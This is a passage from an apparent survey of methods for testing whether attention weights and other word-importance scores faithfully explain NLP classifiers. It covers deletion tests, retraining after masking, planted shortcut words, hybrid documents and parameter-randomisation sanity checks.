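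Pearson's correlation can err in the other direction, because one large value can dominate it. Suppose that attention and gradients both give "dull" a score of 0.72. Attention gives "wastes" 0.12 and each of the other eight words 0.02, while the gradients give "fine" 0.12 and the others 0.02. The correlation is 0.98, although the two rank different words second. The number of words that two measures share in their top three or five would be easier to interpret.

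Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection. They argue that if noise among unimportant words were the whole problem, it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which remained higher. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the problem is only noise, but gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree even on effects too small for a reader of a heatmap to notice. Jain and Wallace also allow that attention might agree strongly with the other measures on the top few words.

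### Attention in transformers and language models

The classifiers in the original dispute had a single layer of attention just before the output. But the base version of BERT, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. Getting one number per word requires combining these weights.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two methods that have become standard. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices $A^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers, after averaging each with the identity matrix $I$ to account for information that bypasses the attention:

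$$R = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac12\bigl(A^{(\ell)} + I\bigr).$$

This formula doesn't depend on the output, so rollout gives the same weights whichever class we want to explain. Relevance propagation depends on the class because it passes that class's score backwards, keeping the total the same in every layer.

A model can also learn how to combine the heads. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network to predict human rationales from the attention weights in BERT's last layer. The network learned from hate speech and grammar tasks, then marked words in film-review sentences. Its F1 score against human marks was 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best of thirteen existing methods. Attention weights therefore contain information that helps find plausible words, though not necessarily faithful ones.

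Attention patterns may also look plausible when the model has been damaged. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They also found that by the middle layers a hidden state no longer closely resembled the vector of the word at its position. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in recurrent networks.

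Several recent studies repeat the weight-changing experiment with language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, steered attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation in four fairly small models. Average attention on these words rose by 16% to 24%, but behaviour hardly changed in two models, seemed to get worse in one and showed mixed effects in the other. The increases were small in absolute terms (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in one model), and Dangal and Shakya confirmed them only for words five positions away, not at the longer distances where they tested behaviour.

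Larger changes can make a model's predictions much worse. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced the attention weights of whole heads with the output of short programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs written to imitate them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1000%, a larger increase than switching the heads off caused.

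Shuffling the attention weights can affect a transformer much more than it affected the recurrent classifiers, whose predictions often barely changed. Wrong weights in an early layer of a transformer send the wrong information to every later layer, and predicting the next word is harder than choosing between two classes. Attention weights can therefore be essential to a transformer's output, but they still may not show which words of a review decided its label, because each head moves information between states that already combine information from several words.

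Comparing attention in successes and failures gives similarly mixed results. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed, and the share on the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The study calls attention a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model uses it.

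On the other hand, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that four language models paid more attention to examples in the prompt that had higher scores. The rank correlation averaged between 0.30 and 0.43 over all layers and heads, and reached 0.71 in the best layer of the largest model. The averages are the fairer figures, because the best of 80 layers will always look better than a typical one.

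Some researchers still defend attention as an explanation, usually with a narrower claim. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) considers attention weights justified when the goal is "architectural faithfulness", which means building explanations from quantities the model computes. This is a weaker requirement than showing what a prediction depends on. It also uses the weights to calculate Shapley values instead of relying on the weights alone.

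Other papers keep the heatmap but add a test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter to justify highlighting sentences in legal cases by attention, then checks how the predictions change when those sentences are removed. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which adds information from a graph to a model's attention, does not treat a changed attention pattern as enough evidence that the model's behaviour changed. It repeats each attention measurement with the new mechanism switched off, and also compares the text the model generates with and without it.

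## What happens when the top-weighted words are removed or kept alone?

To test whether a classifier's prediction depends on the words with the highest attention weights, researchers remove words from the text and run the classifier again. This is more direct than changing the weights, which leaves the text untouched and so can't show that dependence. If the weights are faithful, removing the top-weighted words should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little.

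### The deletion test

A deletion test usually has six steps:

1. Classify a text and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the words by weight.
3. Remove the top word, or the top few per cent, and classify what is left.
4. Continue down the ranking and record the probability after each removal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a control ranking, usually several random orders of the same words.
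6. Average the results over many texts and compare the two curves.

This test also works for wrong predictions, unlike a comparison with human rationales. If the word "war" caused a classifier to label a favourable review negative, removing it should lower the classifier's confidence in the negative label, so a high weight on "war" scores well on this test.

The test does need a single ranking, so Lyu and Liu would first have to decide how to combine their sets of weights.

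### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues condensed the test into two numbers. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top words and $p(r)$ is the probability when the classifier sees only those words. Faithful weights should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because that score measures how much of the prediction the top words fail to preserve.

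Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing the two top-weighted words lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Removing two random words instead lowers the probability to 0.86, a drop of only 0.04. The top two words therefore matter more to this prediction than most others.

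Without a comparison to removing random words, the drop of 0.60 would be impossible to interpret. A brittle classifier might fall to 0.35 whenever a review loses any two words, and removing the top two would then lower the probability by only 0.05 more. Sufficiency also needs a control. If the classifier gives a blank text a probability of 0.80, a probability of 0.85 on the top two words alone is an increase of only 0.05.

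Random words are a weak control because many of them are function words. Random nouns and adjectives, or the strongest words in a sentiment dictionary, would be a harder test.

DeYoung and colleagues calculated both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, then averaged each score across the five percentages. Their film reviews average 774 words and punctuation marks, so the top 1% is about 8 of these and the top 50% is 387. The table shows the results for these reviews and for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a source text.

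| Ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On film reviews, all three methods beat random scores on both measures. On FEVER, attention did no better than chance. Its sufficiency of 0.122 is hard to judge without the last row, which shows that random words preserved the prediction just as well. On a third dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, keeping the words with the most attention was worse than keeping random ones (0.583 against 0.487).

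LIME's lead is less surprising than it looks, because LIME also gets its scores by deleting words.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) ran one of the first careful deletion tests on text in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* They trained convolutional networks to sort posts into the 20 groups of the 20 Newsgroups dataset, the best of which reached 80.2% accuracy. Then they took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, ranked the words by layer-wise relevance propagation, and removed up to 50 words per post by setting their vectors to zero. They compared this ranking with one based on squared gradients and with ten random orders.

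On posts that the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when the most relevant words were removed first. The drop was steeper for networks whose filters spanned two or three words than for one with single-word filters, presumably because removing a word also disrupts its neighbours.

The other two experiments used posts that the network had misclassified. Removing the words that counted most against the correct class raised accuracy, and so did removing the words that most supported the wrong class. Accuracy on these posts starts at zero, so removing words can't lower it. The result is meaningful because removing the words picked by relevance propagation raised accuracy more than removing random words did. Squared gradients can't show that a word counts against a class, and removing the words they ranked lowest had even less effect than removing random ones.

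Arras and colleagues also tested the relevance scores without deleting anything. They summarised each post as a weighted sum of its word vectors,

$$d = \sum_t R_t\, v_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the relevance of the word at position $t$ and $v_t$ is its vector. They then classified half of the test posts by finding the most similar summaries in the other half and taking a vote among their true classes. If relevance picks out topical words, posts on the same topic should end up close together.

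| Weights in the summary | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.621 |
| tf-idf | 0.682 |
| Relevance, one score per word | 0.785 |
| Relevance, one score per vector entry | 0.808 |

The improvement over tf-idf is large, but it doesn't show that words with high relevance scores are informative. The scores explain the class the network predicted, so they can leak that prediction into the summary. The network is right about 80% of the time, so summaries that recorded only its prediction would score about as well as the best row of the table. Giving each word the same weight in every post, equal to its average relevance, would largely prevent this leak.

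The deletion experiments are therefore better evidence. They also used scores that depend on the class, but they measured how removing the words affected the classifier.

### Removing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied deletion to attention weights. They set the weight at one position to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink to a size the output layer was never trained on. They left the hidden states unchanged, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

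Serrano and Smith mainly used the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues. They removed weights only from its final layer, which weights sentences, so each removal took out a whole sentence. The average text length ranged from 4 sentences for Amazon reviews to 16 for IMDB reviews.

One experiment compared removing the largest weight with removing another weight at random. In 84.2% to 89.6% of test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classifier's decision. When only one of them did, it was usually the removal of the largest weight. For 8.7% of questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted topic but removing the random sentence did not. The reverse happened for 1.3%.

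The high share of unchanged decisions may be due to repetition in the texts rather than a failure of attention. If a question mentions sport in three sentences, no single sentence decides its topic, so no ranking could find one that does. Serrano and Smith offer this explanation, although they were surprised by how often it must apply to texts with so few sentences.

In their other experiment, Serrano and Smith avoided this problem by removing weights from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, few removals should be enough. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of weights that changes the decision, but even a review with 16 sentences has 65,536 possible sets. They instead compared the attention ranking with rankings based on gradients, which measure how the decision responds to a small change in each weight.

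Gradients often found smaller decisive sets than attention did in a comparison of 16 models that mix information between positions, including some with a single layer of attention over all the words. In ten of the models, gradients needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, texts where gradients needed fewer removals were at least 1.6 times as common as texts where attention did.

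Part of the reason is that attention weights have no sign. Removing "dull" from the toy sentence "a brilliant but dull film" strengthens the positive prediction. Ranking by attention uses some of the removals on such words, while the gradient with respect to a weight reflects the value at that position. Lyu and Liu's model, which is meant to pick out both praise and criticism, would do badly on this test for the same reason. A fairer test of its weights would count a change in either direction.

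The results also depend on whether the hidden states mix information from different words. In recurrent networks with attention over words, the decision often stayed the same until most positions were removed. In models without mixing, where each position held only its own word, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Words that hide each other's importance

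Redundant words such as "dull" and "dreary", which lower each other's leave-one-out scores, also distort deletion curves. Suppose a classifier assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being negative if it contains either word or both, and 0.40 if it contains neither. If a ranking puts "dull" first and "dreary" tenth, the deletion curve stays flat for nine removals, even though "dull" alone is enough for the verdict, as its top rank suggests.

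Here, sufficiency shows that "dull" is informative when comprehensiveness does not, because the classifier makes the same prediction from "dull" alone. In "not bad", removing "not" may reverse the prediction, but "not" alone gives the classifier very little information, so comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is poor. Researchers who report only one of the two scores can't distinguish these cases from weights that are wrong.

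Another remedy is to recompute the weights after each removal. Once "dull" is gone, a faithful method should rank "dreary" first, because the prediction now depends on it. The curve then drops after two removals instead of ten.

### Texts with holes

A review without its opinion words is unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier's prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. Earlier researchers had argued that one can't tell which of these caused the change. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument isn't quite right, because for a given trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output.

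Their own objection is that the result depends on things nobody means to measure. They imagine a transformer that learns to classify single words by sentiment. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The model's only input is then a token that never occurred in its sentiment training. Its output and the importance score therefore depend largely on accidents such as the random starting values, whereas people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data.

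How a researcher removes a word also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five ways:

- put a mask token in its place
- stop the rest of the network from attending to it
- cut it out and close the gap
- replace its vector with zeros
- average the predictions over plausible substitutes from a language model.

One experiment compared removal methods by using each to remove the same random words from the inputs of ordinary fine-tuned transformers, then measuring accuracy. Because the missing words were the same, any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on SST sentences, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Averaging over substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because a plausible substitute can introduce the wrong sentiment.

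Differences of this size can change the outcome of a deletion test. If one team replaces words with zero vectors and another replaces them with mask tokens, their comprehensiveness scores aren't comparable, even for the same model and weights.

Hase and colleagues addressed this by training the classifier on texts with missing words. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The difference between the methods of removing words almost disappeared.

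Training on incomplete texts also changed the explanation scores. To see how high the scores could go, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness of the best sets was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained this way. Much of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary models may therefore have come from the gaps left by removing them. The comparison isn't perfect, because the additional training may also have led the models to spread their reliance over more words.

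This search is a much stronger baseline than a single random ranking. With the same budget of about 1,000 model runs per text, it beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, so LIME's top words were often far from the best available set. But a search that optimises a score will also exploit the score's flaws. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, the best sets had a sufficiency of −1.5 points for ordinary models, meaning that these words alone made the models slightly more confident than the full text did. For models given the additional training, the figure was 15.4 points.

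### Retraining after deletion

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy for image classifiers, which is to remove the supposedly important parts from all the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, a drop in accuracy can't be explained by the inputs being unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to text.

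Redundant words cause even more trouble here than in an ordinary deletion test. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the weights mark "great" and the researcher masks it, the new model can learn to use "liked" and do just as well. The weights then look worthless, although the original model may have relied entirely on "great".

The recursive version recomputes the weights with each new model. It masks the top 10% of the words in every text, retrains, ranks the remaining words again, masks another 10%, and so on. A faithful method then finds "liked" in the second round. On hospital notes about diabetes, which are quite repetitive, gradient scores looked faithful only under the recursive version.

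To summarise the curves, Madsen and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - b(1)\bigr)\,dr}.$$

Here $p(r)$ is the performance after masking a share $r$ of the words, chosen by weight, and $b(r)$ is the performance after masking the same share at random. The result is 0 if the weights are no better than chance and 1 if the first masking step destroys all the usable information. The next table gives this result in per cent for a recurrent network with attention and for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT.

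| Word scores | SST, recurrent | SST, RoBERTa | IMDB, recurrent | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | – | 29.8 | – |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Input times gradient | 28.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

On IMDB, attention came close to the best method, while plain gradients were barely distinguishable from random scores. Jain and Wallace evaluated attention by comparing it with scores similar to these gradients, so the low agreement they found on IMDB doesn't necessarily mean that attention picks out the wrong words.

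No method scored best for every task and model. On SNLI's sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa but −13.9 for the recurrent network, which is worse than masking words at random. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure faithfulness separately for each combination of task and model.

However, besides taking computing time, retraining produces a new model at each step, so the test can't establish whether the weights describe the original model. It shows what networks of that type can still learn without certain words, which depends heavily on how much information the remaining words carry. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

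Masking can also leak the labels, because the scores are computed for the correct class. The word "bad" scores high in negative reviews, so it is masked there. It then remains mainly in positive reviews, such as one that calls a film "not bad", and a new model trained on the masked data can learn that the word signals praise. Performance can even rise as more words are masked. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make weights look less faithful than they are, but never more faithful.

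### Models that expect missing words

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid both the strange inputs and the repeated retraining. They fine-tune a single model, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in each text of the other half. They use the same model for ordinary predictions and for the deletion test, so the results apply to the model that people would use.

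Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model to handle heavily masked text. Pretraining for models like RoBERTa usually masks 12% or 15% of the input, while a deletion test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning on complete texts also tends to make a model lose what it learned about mask tokens.

They also check whether the preparation worked. During the deletion test, they compare the model's internal vectors for the masked test texts with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts, and a statistical test flags texts whose vectors look unusual. Passing this test doesn't prove that an input is normal, but earlier deletion tests had no such check.

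They applied the method to 16 datasets and nine ways of scoring words. Scores computed by masking words were generally more faithful than scores computed from gradients. Because the test now took little computation, they could also search directly for the masking order that damages the prediction most. Such an order is useful as an explanation, but its good result on the deletion test is not independent evidence, because the search optimised that result.

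The method requires training the model this way from the start, so it can't fix a test of an existing classifier such as Lyu and Liu's. It could only show how a new version of that classifier behaves.

In 2026, Madsen and colleagues extended the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining with Steerling-8B. They require that the model has trained on the kind of altered text that the word scores refer to, and that the scores predict the effect of an alteration to within a stated error. Masked pretraining meets the first requirement.

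The second is harder to meet when several words are removed at once. In the example with "dull" and "dreary", removing both words lowers the probability by 0.55, but each has a leave-one-out score of zero, so adding the scores predicts no change. Training on masked texts makes the measured fall trustworthy, but it doesn't make single-word scores add up to the effect of removing the words together.

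### Holding the amount of text constant

Most deletion tests use only the order of the weights. Some newer tests also use the weights' size, keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. A word with a score of 0.9 is kept in about nine out of ten random versions of the text, and a word with a score of 0.1 in about one. To test removal, the researcher instead removes each word with a probability equal to its score.

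In January 2026, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identified a bias in these tests. Methods that give words higher average scores keep more of the text, which helps preserve the prediction. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores got 0.132 for preserving the prediction, and attention got 0.052. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, a gradient method introduced in the same paper, which kept 62 words.

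The correction raises every score $s_i$ in a text of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, one method might score four words 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The first set of scores keeps 1.16 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. With a target of $\pi = 0.45$, the first method gets $\alpha = 0.5$ and the second gets $\alpha = 1$. Both then have the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so they get the same result, as they should, because their original scores differed only in scale.

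Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the changes in the model's output after the two kinds of alteration, and let $\Delta_0$ be the change when the whole text is blank. The two results are

$$\text{keeping} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0},$$

and higher is better for both. The experiments vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under each curve. The table shows four of the nine sets of scores for two language models on 2,000 IMDb reviews and 2,000 sentences from SST2, a version of SST with two classes.

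| Test | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping, IMDb, Llama | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.585 | 0.590 |
| Keeping, IMDb, Mistral | 0.401 | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.481 |
| Keeping, SST2, Llama | 0.549 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| Keeping, SST2, Mistral | 0.317 | 0.453 | 0.451 | 0.414 |
| Removal, IMDb, Llama | 0.412 | 0.433 | 0.410 | 0.437 |
| Removal, IMDb, Mistral | 0.420 | 0.463 | 0.442 | 0.436 |
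| Removal, SST2, Llama | 0.312 | 0.296 | 0.304 | 0.315 |
| Removal, SST2, Mistral | 0.466 | 0.336 | 0.435 | 0.431 |

When the test kept the highly scored words, all eight real methods beat random scores on both datasets. When it removed those words instead, random scores on SST2 beat every method for Mistral and every method except Grad-ELLM for Llama. Grad-ELLM had the best average for removal over all five datasets in the study, but that average does not show how little the methods differed from chance on short sentences.

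The correction accounts for how much text is removed, but not for how unnatural the remaining input is. The test removes a word by setting its vector to zero, and neither model was trained on inputs like that. On BoolQ, Llama's removal areas ranged from 1.56 to 2.40. An area above 1 is possible only if a partly erased text changed the output more than a completely blank one did. Lost information can't easily explain that, so at least some of the effect probably comes from the unnatural input.

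Attention did better in an ordinary deletion test on the same models and datasets, which removed words in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and measured how often the decision changed. On SST2, attention reached 0.331 for Llama and 0.355 for Mistral, while random scores reached 0.287 and 0.290. So on SST2, the same attention weights did better than random scores when their order determined which words were removed, but did worse when their size did. To decide which test to believe, researchers need texts in which they already know what the model relies on, such as texts with planted words.

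## How can a test be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four attribution methods to a BERT classifier's reading of a film-review sentence, and they disagree about the word "eastwood". Gradient length gives it the highest score, input-times-gradient and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. Nobody can say which method is right, because nobody knows how much the classifier relies on Eastwood's name. Deletion tests can't show which is right if they contradict each other, as they did for attention weights on SST2. Some researchers have therefore built cases in which they know at least part of the right answer in advance.

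### Planting words that fix the label

Bastings and colleagues insert artificial words into real texts. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the planted words and a rule. In the simplest rule, "#0" means that the label is negative and "#1" that it is positive.
2. Copy random texts from the dataset, insert the planted words at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, so that they make up a sixth of the total.
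3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Run both models on new texts that all contain planted words.
5. Score the words of these texts with each method and see how high the planted words rank.

Step 4 confirms that the model relies on the planted words. The rule ignores the rest of the text, so only the planted words can predict the label. The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the new labels right, and the models trained on the original data got 50%. The mixed training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, so these models had still learned to classify reviews.

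Bastings and colleagues also tried two rules that depend on a pair of words. In the "token in context" rule, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another planted word is present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label. Real reviews contain similar patterns. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which no single word is enough to determine the label.

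If there are $k$ planted words, precision is the fraction of the $k$ top-ranked words that are planted. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted word. For example, if a method ranks two planted words first and ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9. The table shows precision on IMDB for a recurrent network and for BERT.

| Word scores | Recurrent, one word | Recurrent, in context | Recurrent, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
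|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All four methods find a single planted word in the recurrent network. With two planted words, their results differ, and their order depends on the rule. Input-times-gradient shares first place for the ordered pair but is last for the token in context, where its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 of a random order. Its scores can be negative, so it may have given one of the two words a negative score and placed it at the bottom of the list. Gradient length had a precision of 0.50 and a mean rank of 22, which suggests that it usually put one planted word at the top and the other not far below.

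For BERT, gradient length was clearly the best method under both two-word rules on all three datasets, the third of which contains toxic comments. With a single planted word, gradient length had a precision of 0.99 on each dataset, and the best versions of LIME did about as well. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, make its gradients less noisy.

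Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A word's gradient is a vector, and scoring the word by the average of the vector's entries instead of by the vector's length reduced precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients need a blank input to start from. For a single planted word in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.99 with a blank made of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. A paper that reports using integrated gradients without describing the blank input therefore leaves out an important detail.

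Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention weights, although their recurrent network has them. Lyu and Liu could run the test on their own model by planting words in MR. They should count a success only if the top weight falls on the planted word, not on a neighbouring word whose state carries the planted word's effect.

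### From planted words to ordinary ones

The main objection to this test is that success on planted words may not carry over to ordinary ones. The planted word "#0" never occurs in natural text, determines the label by itself, and has a vector that the model learned only from the altered texts. An ordinary word like "dull" only makes one label more likely, overlaps in meaning with "dreary", and changes its effect after "not". A method could therefore be good at finding one decisive word but poor at ranking several weaker ones.

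Bastings and colleagues tried to make the planted words less foreign. For the two-word rules, they also put one of the planted words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model had to learn when to ignore that word. They limited their claim to finding simple shortcuts that a model has learned, such as the numerical ratings, and accepted that other shortcuts might give different results.

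This is a fair reply for someone who wants to debug a classifier, but it doesn't cover the claim that a model's weights pick out informative words in general. The results support the objection, since input-times-gradient dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule grew from one planted word to two. If success doesn't carry over even between two kinds of planted word, it is hard to assume that it will for "dull". Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a word that decides the label alone, there is little reason to trust its scores for weaker words in the same model.

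A harder version could use planted words that vary in reliability, such as words that appear with a positive label in 60%, 80% and 95% of cases. The researcher would insert each word into new reviews to measure how strongly the model responds to it. If the weights are faithful, words that produce a stronger response should have larger weights.

### Joining pieces of different texts

Another approach combines sentences from different documents without adding or changing any words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split test documents into sentences, shuffled them, and joined ten at a time into a hybrid document, which a trained classifier then assigned to a class. If the classifier chose "electronics", the evidence should lie in a sentence from an electronics post, so a method scored a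 hit if its top-ranked word came from such a sentence. The researchers discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the source documents, which removed 14% to 20% of hybrids for 20 Newsgroups and almost none for Yelp reviews.

The table gives the share of hits for a recurrent network (an LSTM) and a convolutional one. The same paper introduced LIMSSE, a variant of LIME. It runs the classifier on stretches of up to six words, instead of deleting scattered words, and fits a linear model to the results.

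| Word scores | Newsgroups, recurrent | Newsgroups, convolutional | Yelp, recurrent | Yelp, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

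A random word does well on Yelp because there are only two classes and the classifier tends to choose the one that supplied more of the text. Leave-one-out scores on the convolutional network, at 0.61, therefore did worse than picking a word at random. Redundancy probably explains this, since ten review sentences usually contain several opinions.

A word can score well on the test even if no annotator would mark it. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. Relevance propagation highlighted the name in one post, but the human annotator had not marked it.

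The known answer is only approximate, as Poerner and colleagues acknowledge. A positive review can contain a complaint, and it almost certainly contains neutral sentences. They argue that such errors affect all methods alike, so comparisons remain valid even if the absolute numbers are off. A bigger worry is that a program could pass without examining the classifier. Given the predicted class, it could choose the word with the highest information gain for that class, and this word would usually come from the right piece. A method can therefore score high by choosing words that predict the class, even if the classifier didn't rely on them.

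### Destroying what the model learned

One can also test a method without knowing which words matter, by removing what the model has learned and checking whether the scores change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained models on shuffled labels, which leave no real relation between image and label to explain, until the models had memorised more than 95% of the labels.

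Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative values as it passes gradients backwards, produced almost the same picture after all the layers were randomised. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

With integrated gradients and input-times-gradient, the bird in a photograph was still recognizable in the scores after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones at all. Both methods multiply by the input, so its shape stays visible in the scores whatever the model does. An analyst who only looked at the pictures might therefore accept scores from a network trained on random labels.

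Passing the test doesn't prove that a method works. A method that returned new random numbers each time would pass, because its scores would change. Failing doesn't always mean a method is bad either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the data. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

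Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, brought the test to text, with four transformers and four datasets including IMDB and SST2. They compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one and with a second trained one that differed only in its random starting values. For each pair, they took the top quarter of the tokens under each model, $A$ and $B$, and computed

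$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Both trained models predicted a positive label for a review sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". One model's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and the other's included "heart", "suspense" and two fragments of "deftly". The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn", so $J = 2/10$. Two random quarters of the tokens would score about 0.14. The next table shows averages, in per cent, over all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

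| Word scores | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

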